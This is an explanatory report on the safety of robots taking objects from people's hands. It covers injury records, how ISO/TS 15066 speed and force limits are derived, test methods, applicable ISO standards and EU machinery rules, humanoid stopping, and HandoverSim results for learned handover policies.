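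Workers' compensation claims include minor injuries as well as severe ones. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved medical care only or no more than a week off work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. There were 38 crushing injuries and fewer than five amputations. Moving or stationary equipment caught or squeezed the worker in 144 cases and struck the worker in 301. Severe injury reports therefore describe the worst accidents but exaggerate how often someone loses a finger in a robot accident.

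Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This does not show that three-quarters of the injuries came from the lightweight arms sold as collaborative robots, because reviewers judged from descriptions of one to three sentences and included tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling. The claims also go back to 2001, long before ISO/TS 15066 existed, and only 31% of the descriptions made clear that the robot had no cage around it.

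Most deaths involving robots happen in circumstances other than handovers. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths, most of them apparently involving traditional industrial robots. According to the records, someone was doing maintenance in 24 of these cases, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. The usual precaution is to cut the power and lock it off before anyone enters the robot's cage, but this doesn't work for a handover because the robot has to be running while a hand is next to it.

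South Korea's records are similarly skewed toward industry. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Neither Layne's tables nor those of Suresh and colleagues have a category for handovers. If a gripper caught a worker's thumb as the worker passed it a part, the claim would probably appear under "caught in or compressed by equipment", along with claims from people who had reached into a jammed machine. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), notes that injury databases have no standard codes for robots and do not describe in detail how an accident happened. Layne and Suresh's team both had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot", which would miss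 any accident described in other words.

A count of handover injuries would not give a rate, either. Fifty pinched fingers in a year would be a serious problem in 10,000 handovers, but a much smaller one in 100 million. None of these records includes the number of handovers, or even the hours people spent within reach of a robot. Ohio's claims fell by about half over the 20 years, but without such figures it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from safer robots and how much from people working near them less.

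All four sets of records also come from workplaces, and the most recent ends in 2022, so they cannot show how often newer humanoid and household robots hurt people. The boy in Moscow would not have appeared in any of them, because he was a child at a chess tournament, not an employee.

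## How safety standards turn pain limits into speed limits

A robot's controller cannot act on a pain limit directly, because by the time a sensor registers 280 newtons on someone's knuckles, the robot has already hit them. Engineers therefore convert the limits into quantities the controller can check before contact, namely how far away the person is and how fast the arm is moving. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), lists four methods of protecting people who share a space with a robot. In two of them, the robot either stands still or moves only as a person guides it by hand. The other two, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting, let the robot move by itself near people, so they matter most for a handover.

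Both methods are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distance formula for the first method is in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits for the second are in an informative annex, but the binding text refers to them. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the new standard kept the 2016 limits, so calculations based on them still hold.

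### Keeping far enough away to stop

Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot slow or stop so that it never touches a person while moving. It relies on the protective separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066 defines as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the specification's formula:

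distance = human travel + robot travel while reacting + stopping distance + margins

Suppose a person's hand moves toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot's arm moves toward the hand at 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

- The hand keeps moving for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The arm continues at full speed while the robot reacts and covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres.
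- If the arm then brakes evenly, it averages half its speed and covers 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 metres.

These add up to 0.765 metres before any margins. One margin allows for how far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this margin for a light curtain as 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size of object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects objects 24 millimetres across therefore needs a margin of 8 centimetres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) also uses 8 centimetres, for sensing fine enough to detect a hand. It adds 2 centimetres for uncertainty about the person's position and 2 for the robot's.

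With these margins, the arm has to start braking when the hand is 0.885 metres away. The hand's own movement accounts for nearly three-quarters of that distance. The usual figure of 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed. For a reaching hand or arm, ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, uses 2.0 metres per second, which would raise the braking distance to about 1.05 metres.

A slower arm can come closer. The table assumes that stopping time shrinks in proportion to speed.

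| Arm's speed toward the hand | Distance needed if the hand may move at 1.6 m/s | Distance needed if the hand stays still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.13 m |
| Barely moving | 0.28 m | 0.12 m |

The last row shows why a robot under this method can never move into a hand. The required distance never falls below the margins, even for the slowest arm and a motionless hand, but the distance at contact is zero. The figures in the right-hand column are also optimistic. ISO/TS 15066 lets the robot recalculate the distance from measured speeds, but a hand that is still when measured can start moving before the arm stops.

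The separation a robot needs in practice is often longer, because its reaction time, brakes and sensors do not always perform as they did when new. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the calculation has to use worst-case software times and allow for hardware faults. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second, 2.0 metres from a person. Under nominal conditions, the robot needs 1.90 metres. Wear, a heavier load, heat or a dirty sensor can change the values in the calculation, and under the actual conditions in the example, the robot is 0.86 metres too close.

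### Turning a force into a speed

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set limits. To find the speed that corresponds to a given force, ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents skin and flesh. This model applies, for example, when the flat side of a gripper knocks the back of a hand that is free to swing away.

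1. Just before contact, the robot has mass *m*R and approaches the hand at speed *v*. Its energy of motion is ½ × *m*R × *v*².
2. The flesh compresses until the hand is moving as fast as the robot. Momentum stays the same during the collision, so their common speed is *m*R × *v* / (*m*R + *m*H), where *m*H is the mass of the hand.
3. At that moment, the two masses together have less energy of motion than the robot had before. The difference has gone into compressing the flesh. It equals ½ × μ × *v*², where μ = *m*R × *m*H / (*m*R + *m*H) is the combined mass.
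4. A spring of stiffness *k* stores *F*² / 2*k* when it is pushing back with force *F*. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches *F*:

*v* = *F* / √(μ × *k*)

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption. The force is greatest when the flesh is most compressed, so a later bounce cannot change the peak.

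Two publications reproduce the constants for a hand from the specification's tables. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives a force limit of 140 newtons for pinching a hand and 280 newtons for knocking it. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) also lists 140 newtons, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms.

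ISO/TS 15066 calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram gripper therefore has an effective mass of 11 kilograms. Its combined mass with a 0.6-kilogram hand is 0.6 × 11 / 11.6, or about 0.57 kilograms. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the highest permissible speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.36 metres per second.

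At that speed the robot has about 10 joules of energy, but only 0.52 joules go into the flesh, because the hand is so light that it quickly starts moving with the robot. By the same model, the force peaks about four milliseconds after contact. A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react can't reduce that peak by stopping, so the limit applies to its speed before the collision.

### The hand's own speed, narrow edges and the face

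The limit of 1.36 metres per second applies to the speed at which the robot and hand approach each other, so the hand's own speed must be subtracted from it. People who handed a ring to Pan and colleagues' robot bear moved their hands at 0.64 metres per second on average. If a hand came straight at the arm at that speed, the arm could move at up to 0.72 metres per second. If the hand came at 1.6 metres per second, even a stationary gripper would be unsafe, because by the formula the person would hit it with about 330 newtons.

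A smaller contact area can lower the permissible force, and with it the speed limit. For the back of the non-dominant hand, DGUV lists a pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre for pinching and 380 for a knock. If a gripper's edge knocks the hand over only half a square centimetre, the permissible force is 190 newtons, which limits the combined speed of hand and robot to 0.92 metres per second. The hand's 0.64 would leave 0.28 for the robot. On this part of the hand, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit when the contact area is below about three-quarters of a square centimetre.

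The face has a force limit of 65 newtons, which the specification does not double for a knock. It is as stiff as the hand but has an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms, so it moves away less easily. The table compares the results for the 11-kilogram robot, including those for a hand resting against a wall or counter, which cannot move away.

| Contact | Force limit | Combined mass | Highest approach speed |
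|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand, broad surface | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Free hand, edge touching 0.5 cm² | 190 N | 0.57 kg | 0.92 m/s |
| Hand against a wall or counter | 140 N | 11 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 3.14 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The calculation for the hand against a wall treats the trapped body part as infinitely heavy, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, so the combined mass equals the robot's. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 only lowers the force limit for such cases and leaves the masses unchanged. The standard's method would allow 0.68 metres per second, more than four times the speed calculated here.

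The low limit for the face matters because many robots can't tell which part of a person they are about to touch. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot that can't track body parts has to stay within the limit for the most sensitive region, usually the face. A reach of 50 centimetres takes nearly four seconds at 0.13 metres per second, compared with 0.7 seconds at 0.72 metres per second.

An engineer can avoid most of this delay by keeping the robot away from people's heads. DGUV recommends laying out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, for instance by limiting where the arm can move, and rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx. At a counter, the engineer could restrict the arm to taking objects below chest height. The layout also has to account for people bending down.

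### How the choice of method decides whether a robot may reach

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot can start reaching while the mug is still on its way, but it can't complete the reach. The arm slows down as the gap closes and, in the earlier example, has to stop 28 centimetres from the hand, or 12 if the hand were certain to stay still. The person has to bring the mug the rest of the way.

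Power and force limiting lets the arm touch a person while it is still moving. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 permits this as long as the contact stays within the limits on force, pressure or energy. An engineer who chooses a safety method therefore also decides whether the robot may reach into a person's hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to wait, however well it can recognise an offer.

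Neither formula accounts for whether the person is offering the object. A robot that takes a mug from someone who is still drinking can stay within every limit on force, pressure and speed. These methods limit how badly a mistaken reach can hurt someone, but another part of the system has to prevent the mistake.

ISO/TS 15066 allows designers to combine methods. A robot could keep its distance while the person is far away, then switch to power and force limiting for the last part of the reach. With the numbers used here and the limit for the face, the switch would make sense at about 43 centimetres, because speed and separation monitoring permits more than 0.13 metres per second beyond that distance and less within it. According to the specification, such transitions are particularly critical. If the robot switches late or misjudges the distance, it could be moving faster near a hand than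 either method permits.

### Why the formula does not cover a finger in the gripper

A robot that waits with an open gripper still has to close it. The jaws are moving parts, so under speed and separation monitoring they have to stay still until the person's fingers are out of the way. That works if the person can rest the mug in the gripper and let go. If the person has to hold the mug while the gripper closes, the designer needs power and force limiting for the jaws, even if the arm never moves toward anyone.

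The speed formula is of little use here because it assumes that the robot's motion supplies all the energy. In a gripper, the motor keeps pushing after the jaws have met the finger. Suppose the moving jaw has a mass of 0.1 kilograms, closes at 0.1 metres per second and presses with up to 60 newtons. If a finger is trapped against the mug, the formula predicts a peak of about 9 newtons from the impact, but the motor then raises the force to 60 newtons. Halving the closing speed would halve the impact force, but the motor would still press with 60 newtons. Slower closing gives the person more time to pull away, but reducing the final squeeze requires a lower grip force.

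That force must also meet the pressure limit. If the jaw touches half a square centimetre of the forefinger pad, 60 newtons produce a pressure of 120 newtons per square centimetre, well below the specification's limit of 270 for the non-dominant hand, though later experiments have cast doubt on that limit.

Many objects can be held with far less than 60 newtons. Two rubber-faced jaws with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can keep an empty 300-gram mug from slipping by squeezing it with about 3 newtons. A full or wet mug needs more force, as does one that the arm moves quickly, but a designer could often still set a grip force that holds the object without hurting a trapped finger.

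According to DGUV, most systems that use power and force limiting are designed around the risk of clamping a hand or lower arm, and pressure is usually the deciding factor because of the edges on tools and workpieces. The guidance also requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. For a handover, the gripper needs its own release, because releasing the arm does not open the jaws.

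### How engineers measure the forces

Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 standard requires force and pressure to be measured where contact can occur. The company that installs the robot must also record the contact areas and effective masses in the instruction handbook. Sirris, a Belgian research centre, notes that ISO/TS 15066 set limits but gave no specific guidance on testing them. A separate document, ISO/PAS 5672, now describes test methods in more detail.

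In the usual procedure described by DGUV, an engineer first lists the contacts that could plausibly occur, including a person reaching in by reflex or picking up something that has fallen. The engineer then runs the robot's program so that the robot makes contact with a measuring device at each chosen place. The device has a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part, 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand, and sensors that record force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. In a knock, the highest reading must stay below the limit for transient contact. The same limit applies to any brief peak at the start of clamping, but the lasting force must stay below the lower limit for quasi-static contact.

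Engineers have to test the robot at the worst-case value of any setting that is not a certified safety function. If the robot's ordinary program limits its grip to 20 newtons but the gripper's motor can produce 100, they have to measure at 100.

DGUV's procedure also fixes the device in place, even when it represents a hand that could swing away. By the spring formula, an 11-kilogram robot would press about 4.4 times as hard on a fixed device as on a free hand of the same stiffness at the same speed. It would reach 280 newtons at 0.31 metres per second against the fixed device, compared with 1.36 against the free hand. Unless the engineer corrects for this, a robot that passes the test must move far more slowly than the calculation allows. Fixing the device makes the results repeatable, but the test may be much too strict for a handover in open space.

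The springs in force-measuring devices differ in stiffness from some parts of the body, which can make the measured forces misleading. IFA, DGUV's research institute, therefore publishes a table for converting them.

### Where the spring model goes wrong

The model treats flesh as a simple spring. Behrens and colleagues call this a considerable simplification, because soft tissue changes stiffness as it compresses and resists fast movements more than slow ones. They add that other researchers have found the model's estimates of peak force to be good. An error in stiffness has a moderate effect on the speed limit. If a hand were twice as stiff as the specification assumes, the limit would fall from 1.36 to 0.96 metres per second.

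Robot mass is harder to estimate, because the effective mass in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the rule of half the moving mass plus the load is often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits an unsafe speed. An error in the mass hardly matters for a free hand, since halving or doubling the robot's 11 kilograms changes the limit only to 1.39 or 1.34 metres per second. It matters more for a hand against a wall, where the same changes give limits of 0.22 or 0.11 metres per second.

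In a handover, the object also adds to the mass of the hand, and the specification's 0.6 kilograms does not include it. If someone firmly grips a 300-gram mug, the hand and mug together weigh 0.9 kilograms and the limit falls to 1.12 metres per second. A person who stiffens their wrist may also put part of the forearm's mass behind the hand. If that brought the total to 2 kilograms, the specification's value for the forearm, the limit would be 0.79 metres per second. No experiment described here has measured this effect, but people tend to tighten their grip on an object when something knocks it.

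Padding has the opposite effect, because the specification's formula leaves out any softness on the robot's side. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision tests on two robot arms with a soft, touch-sensitive covering. When the covering triggered an emergency stop, one arm could move at 0.45 metres per second in a clamping test for which the formula allowed only 0.13. Adding the covering's softness to the formula made its predictions more accurate. A padded gripper could therefore justify a faster reach if the engineer measures the forces rather than relying on the standard formula alone.

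Researchers also disagree about how much a larger contact area can raise the speed limit. Zanella and colleagues argue that the force limits assume a contact area of no more than 1 square centimetre, so a robot that makes contact over 2 square centimetres could move twice as fast. DGUV, which commissioned the study behind the pressure limits, tests force and pressure separately and fails a robot that exceeds either limit. It says the force limit should still apply to soft, broad surfaces because they can overload deeper tissue without putting much pressure on the skin.

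The difference is large enough to affect a design. For a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, Zanella and colleagues' results allow a knock to the hand at about 2.0 metres per second. Working backwards from that speed gives a force of 400 newtons, which is what the doubled pressure limit of 400 newtons per square centimetre would permit over 1 square centimetre. With the force limit of 280 newtons, the same robot could approach at 1.39 metres per second. An engineer who follows DGUV should use the lower speed.

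The formula is least useful when the object is sharp. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife would be acceptable. If a blade touches a hundredth of a square centimetre of the back of the hand, the pressure limit allows a force of 3.8 newtons and a speed of less than 2 centimetres per second. These figures mean little for a blade, because the pressure limits come from tests with a blunt block.

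## Which rules cover a robot that takes things from people

The limits a robot must meet depend on where it works and what kind of machine it is. Laws such as the European Union's machinery rules are binding. ISO standards are voluntary, but EU authorities presume that a machine meets the law if it follows a standard they have recognised for that purpose.

### Factory robots after 2025

According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years. Part 1 covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the methods taken from ISO/TS 15066. ISO still describes that specification as a complement to the new standard, so engineers may come across both.

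Part 2 treats only applications as collaborative, so nobody can buy an arm that is already approved for handovers. ISO treats the arm on its own as partly completed machinery. The integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper and a program, has to assess the handover, including any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker starting to hand over a part and then pulling it back for another look.

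Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers small, light robots that cannot move fast or push hard, and Class II covers all others. The built-in safety functions of a Class I robot have less demanding reliability requirements, because a failure would do less harm. The class does not determine whether a robot may touch someone.

### What the factory standard leaves out

ISO 10218-2 does not apply to household consumer products, service robots the public can access, or healthcare. ISO also excludes aids for physically impaired people, and any hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to the robot.

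The factory limits of 140 newtons for pinching a hand and 280 newtons for striking it do not automatically apply to a robot that takes a cup from someone at home or in a care home, even if the arm, gripper and cup are identical to those in a factory canteen. A designer can still adopt these limits, but they may not protect children or frail people.

ISO does not count laboratory automation as medical, so the standard covers a technician handing a vial to a robot arm. If the vial contains acid, the standard does not cover the hazards of handling it. If the arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard does not cover the hazards of the platform driving around. In a hospital, the standard would probably cover an arm in a staff-only kitchen, but not one that collects cups from patients on the ward.

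### Homes, shops and robots that balance

The standard for robots in homes and public places is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use and, according to ISO, considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It excludes industrial and medical applications. The standard therefore naturally fits a robot that takes a cup from someone at home, but a care robot can be hard to classify. Clearing away a patient's cup looks like a service, but holding the cup while the patient swallows medicine might count as medical.

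The revision has been slow to appear. *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a page from Serbia's national standards body (ISS), lists the final draft as registered in July 2025. ISO still listed the draft as awaiting approval in June 2026.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits a two-legged robot in a warehouse. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, from a British manufacturing trade association, reproduces the case for a new standard: ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, it was a committee draft, a much earlier stage than the final draft of ISO 13482.

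Once published, ISO 25785-1 will cover only the robot, and only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for applications, where rules on handovers would most naturally belong. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reported in October that humanoids were within 18 months of leaving their safety cages, but that the standards for working without fences were nowhere near ready.

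| Handover | Standard for the robot | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| A factory worker gives a part to a fixed arm | ISO 10218-2 | Published in February 2025 |
| A warehouse worker gives a part to a two-legged robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Someone at home gives a cup to a household robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| A customer gives a cup to a robot in a café | ISO 13482 | The same |
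| A surgeon gives an instrument to a robot | None of these three | Medical use is outside their scope |

ISS's *ISO/WD 25874.2* describes a planned set of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which may eventually bring the rules for the two closer together. According to its scope, people of any age or ability may use service robots. In April 2026, it was a working draft, the earliest stage of any standard mentioned here.

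### Why a humanoid cannot simply stop

Most safety rules for robot arms assume that stopping makes the arm safe. An arm bolted to the floor can apply its brakes, switch off and stay where it is. But a two-legged robot can fall when it stops, because it keeps its balance by constantly making small corrections. If it loses power, its joints may give way, and if it locks them mid-step, it can topple.

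Suppose a 60-kilogram robot has its centre of mass one metre above the floor and freezes while leaning 2 degrees past the point of balance. It then falls like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean grows roughly as follows:

lean after *t* seconds = 2° × cosh(*t* / 0.32)

The 0.32 seconds is the square root of h/g, where h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cosh starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially, so the lean reaches 30 degrees after about 1.1 seconds. A person handing something to the robot is within reach of it and has little time to get clear. A fall that lowers the robot's centre of mass by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, whereas the robot arm in the earlier calculation for a knock to the hand carried 10 joules.

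A robot that freezes while standing squarely on both feet will stay up if nobody pulls on it. If its centre of mass is 8 centimetres behind the front edge of its feet, a steady horizontal pull of about 43 newtons at a height of 1.1 metres will start to tip it. Someone still holding a mug when the gripper locks around it could pull that hard. Opening the gripper would remove the pull, so a humanoid's emergency response has to include its hands as well as its legs.

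The American company Agility Robotics once put the safety controller for its two-legged robot, Digit, outside the robot. Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped gently and safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

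Agility unveiled the robot's successor, Digit 5, on 15 September (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Digit 5 watches for people and can move out of the way, stand still or sit down. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the choice depends on what sort of human presence it detects. The low position presumably helps because a robot already near the floor has less far to fall.

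This design protects people by keeping the robot away from them. Agility Robotics defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. A worker could leave a part on a shelf for such a robot, but for a direct handover the robot would have to let the worker come much closer. The company expects robots in shops and homes to need far more advanced safety technology and more evidence that it works.

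### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements are general enough to cover how a humanoid stops. Normally, a machine must cut the power to its motors once it has stopped. If the motors must stay powered for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, which could include sitting down.

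Several other requirements apply to handovers. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer therefore could not rely, as chess officials did after the accident in Moscow, on people always giving the robot time to finish. The regulation also requires designers to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, which a robot could do by holding out its gripper to someone who is busy.

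The EU's Machinery Regulation may not apply to a robot in a home kitchen. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. An arm that loads a dishwasher may or may not count as a household appliance, and the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term. A household robot could therefore fall outside both the factory standard and the Machinery Regulation, although the rules for electrical or radio equipment would still apply.

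### When a safety function uses machine learning

For most machines, the manufacturer does not need an outside body to assess the design. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that do require outside assessment. Two concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One is for safety components sold separately. The other is for systems built into a machine, and the outside body has to assess only the system concerned.

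Suppose the robot at the counter uses two neural networks. One moves the arm toward the mug, and the other stops the gripper if it detects fingers between the jaws. The finger detector performs a safety function because its purpose is to reduce a risk. The network that moves the arm does not, provided something else keeps force and speed within the limits. A manufacturer can therefore use a learned policy for the reach and an ordinary program as the safety guard without triggering compulsory outside assessment of the policy. This is reasonable for force, but it means no independent assessor has to check whether the policy can recognise when a person is offering an object.

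The finger detector might also fall outside this requirement. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the much more common networks that learn during development and then stay fixed. The regulation's text gives some support to the narrower reading, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" over its lifetime. Under that reading, a fixed network that detects people would probably be classed instead as a protective device that detects the presence of persons, a category with a different assessment procedure.

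### What changed in 2026

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety function was due to be covered by both the Machinery Regulation and the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, confirms that the Machinery Regulation itself still applies from 20 January 2027.

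Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the move concerning because workers can be seriously injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that much depends on what the Commission writes. The same law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products to 2 August 2028, so the move itself does not explain the wait until 2028. For about a year and a half, a new robot in the EU will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but not the more detailed ones for AI.

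The 2026 law also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which will help determine which systems the new requirements cover. The law's introductory text excludes AI meant solely for convenience or automation from having a safety function, and a handover policy could fit that description. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A handover policy might therefore count if its failure could close a gripper on someone's finger, whatever its maker intended it for.

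### Taking an object that nobody has offered

Neither the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements nor the published scopes of the three ISO standards mention a person offering an object to a robot. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that gently takes a mug from someone who is still drinking may not create one. However, the regulation separately requires designers to reduce psychological stress.

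Two requirements come closer, but both concern machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying levels of autonomy, so they raise the same problem of definition. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including through gestures and body movement, and must tell operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A robot that ignored a person drawing back a mug would not be responding appropriately. A chime before the gripper closes, like the one Leusmann and colleagues used, would help to announce the robot's next action.

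The other requirement is that the machine must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". A robot that takes a mug nobody has offered goes beyond its task if the manufacturer defined that task as accepting mugs people offer, but it might not if the task is collecting used mugs. The European Union's rules leave much of the decision to whoever writes the task description, so a designer who wants the robot to wait for an offer should include that condition there.

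## What learned handover policies do near a human hand

A learned policy waits for a person's hand only if its training favoured waiting or another program makes it wait. Researchers usually train these policies in a physics simulator, because training with real people would be slow and could hurt them. A simulated hand carries an object toward a simulated robot, following either a recording of a real person or a computer-generated path. The policy learns from demonstrations, trial and error, or both. The researchers then run the trained policy on a real arm, whose cameras supply the same kind of input as the simulator did.

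### The first shared test

Robotics teams used to test handovers with their own objects and volunteers, which made their results hard to compare. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulator that gives every policy the same 1,000 handovers. The movements come from recordings of ten people, who each picked up each of 20 household objects five times and held it out to an imagined partner across a table. The simulator replays each recording, which lasts just under three seconds, then freezes the hand with the object held out.

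The robot succeeds if it grasps the object and brings it back to a region just in front of the arm. It can fail in three ways:

- **Contact:** any part of the robot touches any part of the hand.
- **Drop:** the object falls.
- **Timeout:** 13 seconds pass.

The simulator stops at the first of these events, so a robot that brushes a finger can't complete the handover. Chao and colleagues removed two objects that were too large for the gripper and set aside 144 of the remaining scenes as the default test. A robot controlled by a planning program that ignored the hand touched it in 27.8% of those scenes.

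### One policy with and without a wait

Chao and colleagues ran one learned policy, GA-DDPG, on the default test with and without waiting for the hand to stop. When it waited, it touched the hand in 4.86% of scenes and succeeded in 50.0%, taking 7.28 seconds on average. When it started at once, it touched the hand in 9.03% and succeeded in 36.8%, taking 4.80 seconds.

These rates correspond to 7 and 13 contacts, so chance could explain much of the difference. The benchmark's three other tests divide the same recordings by person, by hand or by object. Starting at once produced more contacts in all three. The contact rate rose from 8.9% to 15.6% on the test with separate people, but only from 8.6% to 9.2% on the test with left hands.

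The average times count only successful handovers, so they exclude the attempts that ran to the 13-second limit (37 with waiting and 42 without). They also cover different scenes for each version, because the two versions did not succeed at the same ones. The saving of about 2.5 seconds is slightly less than the time the hand spends moving, so most of it is probably the wait itself.

GA-DDPG had learned to pick up objects that were lying still. Chao and colleagues say it often hit the moving hand or object because it had never learned to adapt to movement. The experiment therefore shows the danger of starting such a policy early, but a policy trained on moving hands might do better.

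The low contact rate with waiting also makes the policy look a little safer than it is, because a robot can't touch a hand it never reaches. Chao and colleagues note that the policy often missed its grasp before the gripper had come close to the hand. The contacts look more serious when compared with the number of successes. There was about one contact for every ten successful handovers with waiting, and one for every four without.

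### Training a policy on moving hands

Christen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, used the same simulator to train a policy as well as to test it. A depth camera on the robot's wrist produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that marks the visible surfaces. The simulator labels each point as hand or object, and the policy turns the labelled points into a small movement of the gripper. Training has two stages:

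1. The hand stops before the robot moves. A planning program, which knows exactly where everything is, demonstrates how to reach the object. The researchers discard any planned grasp that would hit the hand. The policy alternates between these demonstrations and its own attempts.
2. The hand and the robot move during the same period. The planner can't cope with a moving hand, so a frozen copy of the policy from the first stage takes over as teacher while the policy continues to learn by trial and error.

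In both stages, training adjusts the policy to reduce a combined error:

error = λ × difference from the teacher + (1 − λ) × trial-and-error term + error in predicting the final grasp

The weight λ sets how closely the policy must follow its teacher. The trial-and-error term favours movements that lead to reward, which is 1 for a successful handover and 0 for anything else. Touching the hand therefore scores 0, the same as dropping the object. The policy learns to avoid hands partly because contact ends the attempt and partly because the planner's demonstrations avoid them.

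A second network estimates the probability that a grasp from the gripper's current position would succeed. When the probability passes a threshold, the arm moves forward and closes the gripper without further correction, as Yang and colleagues' robots do.

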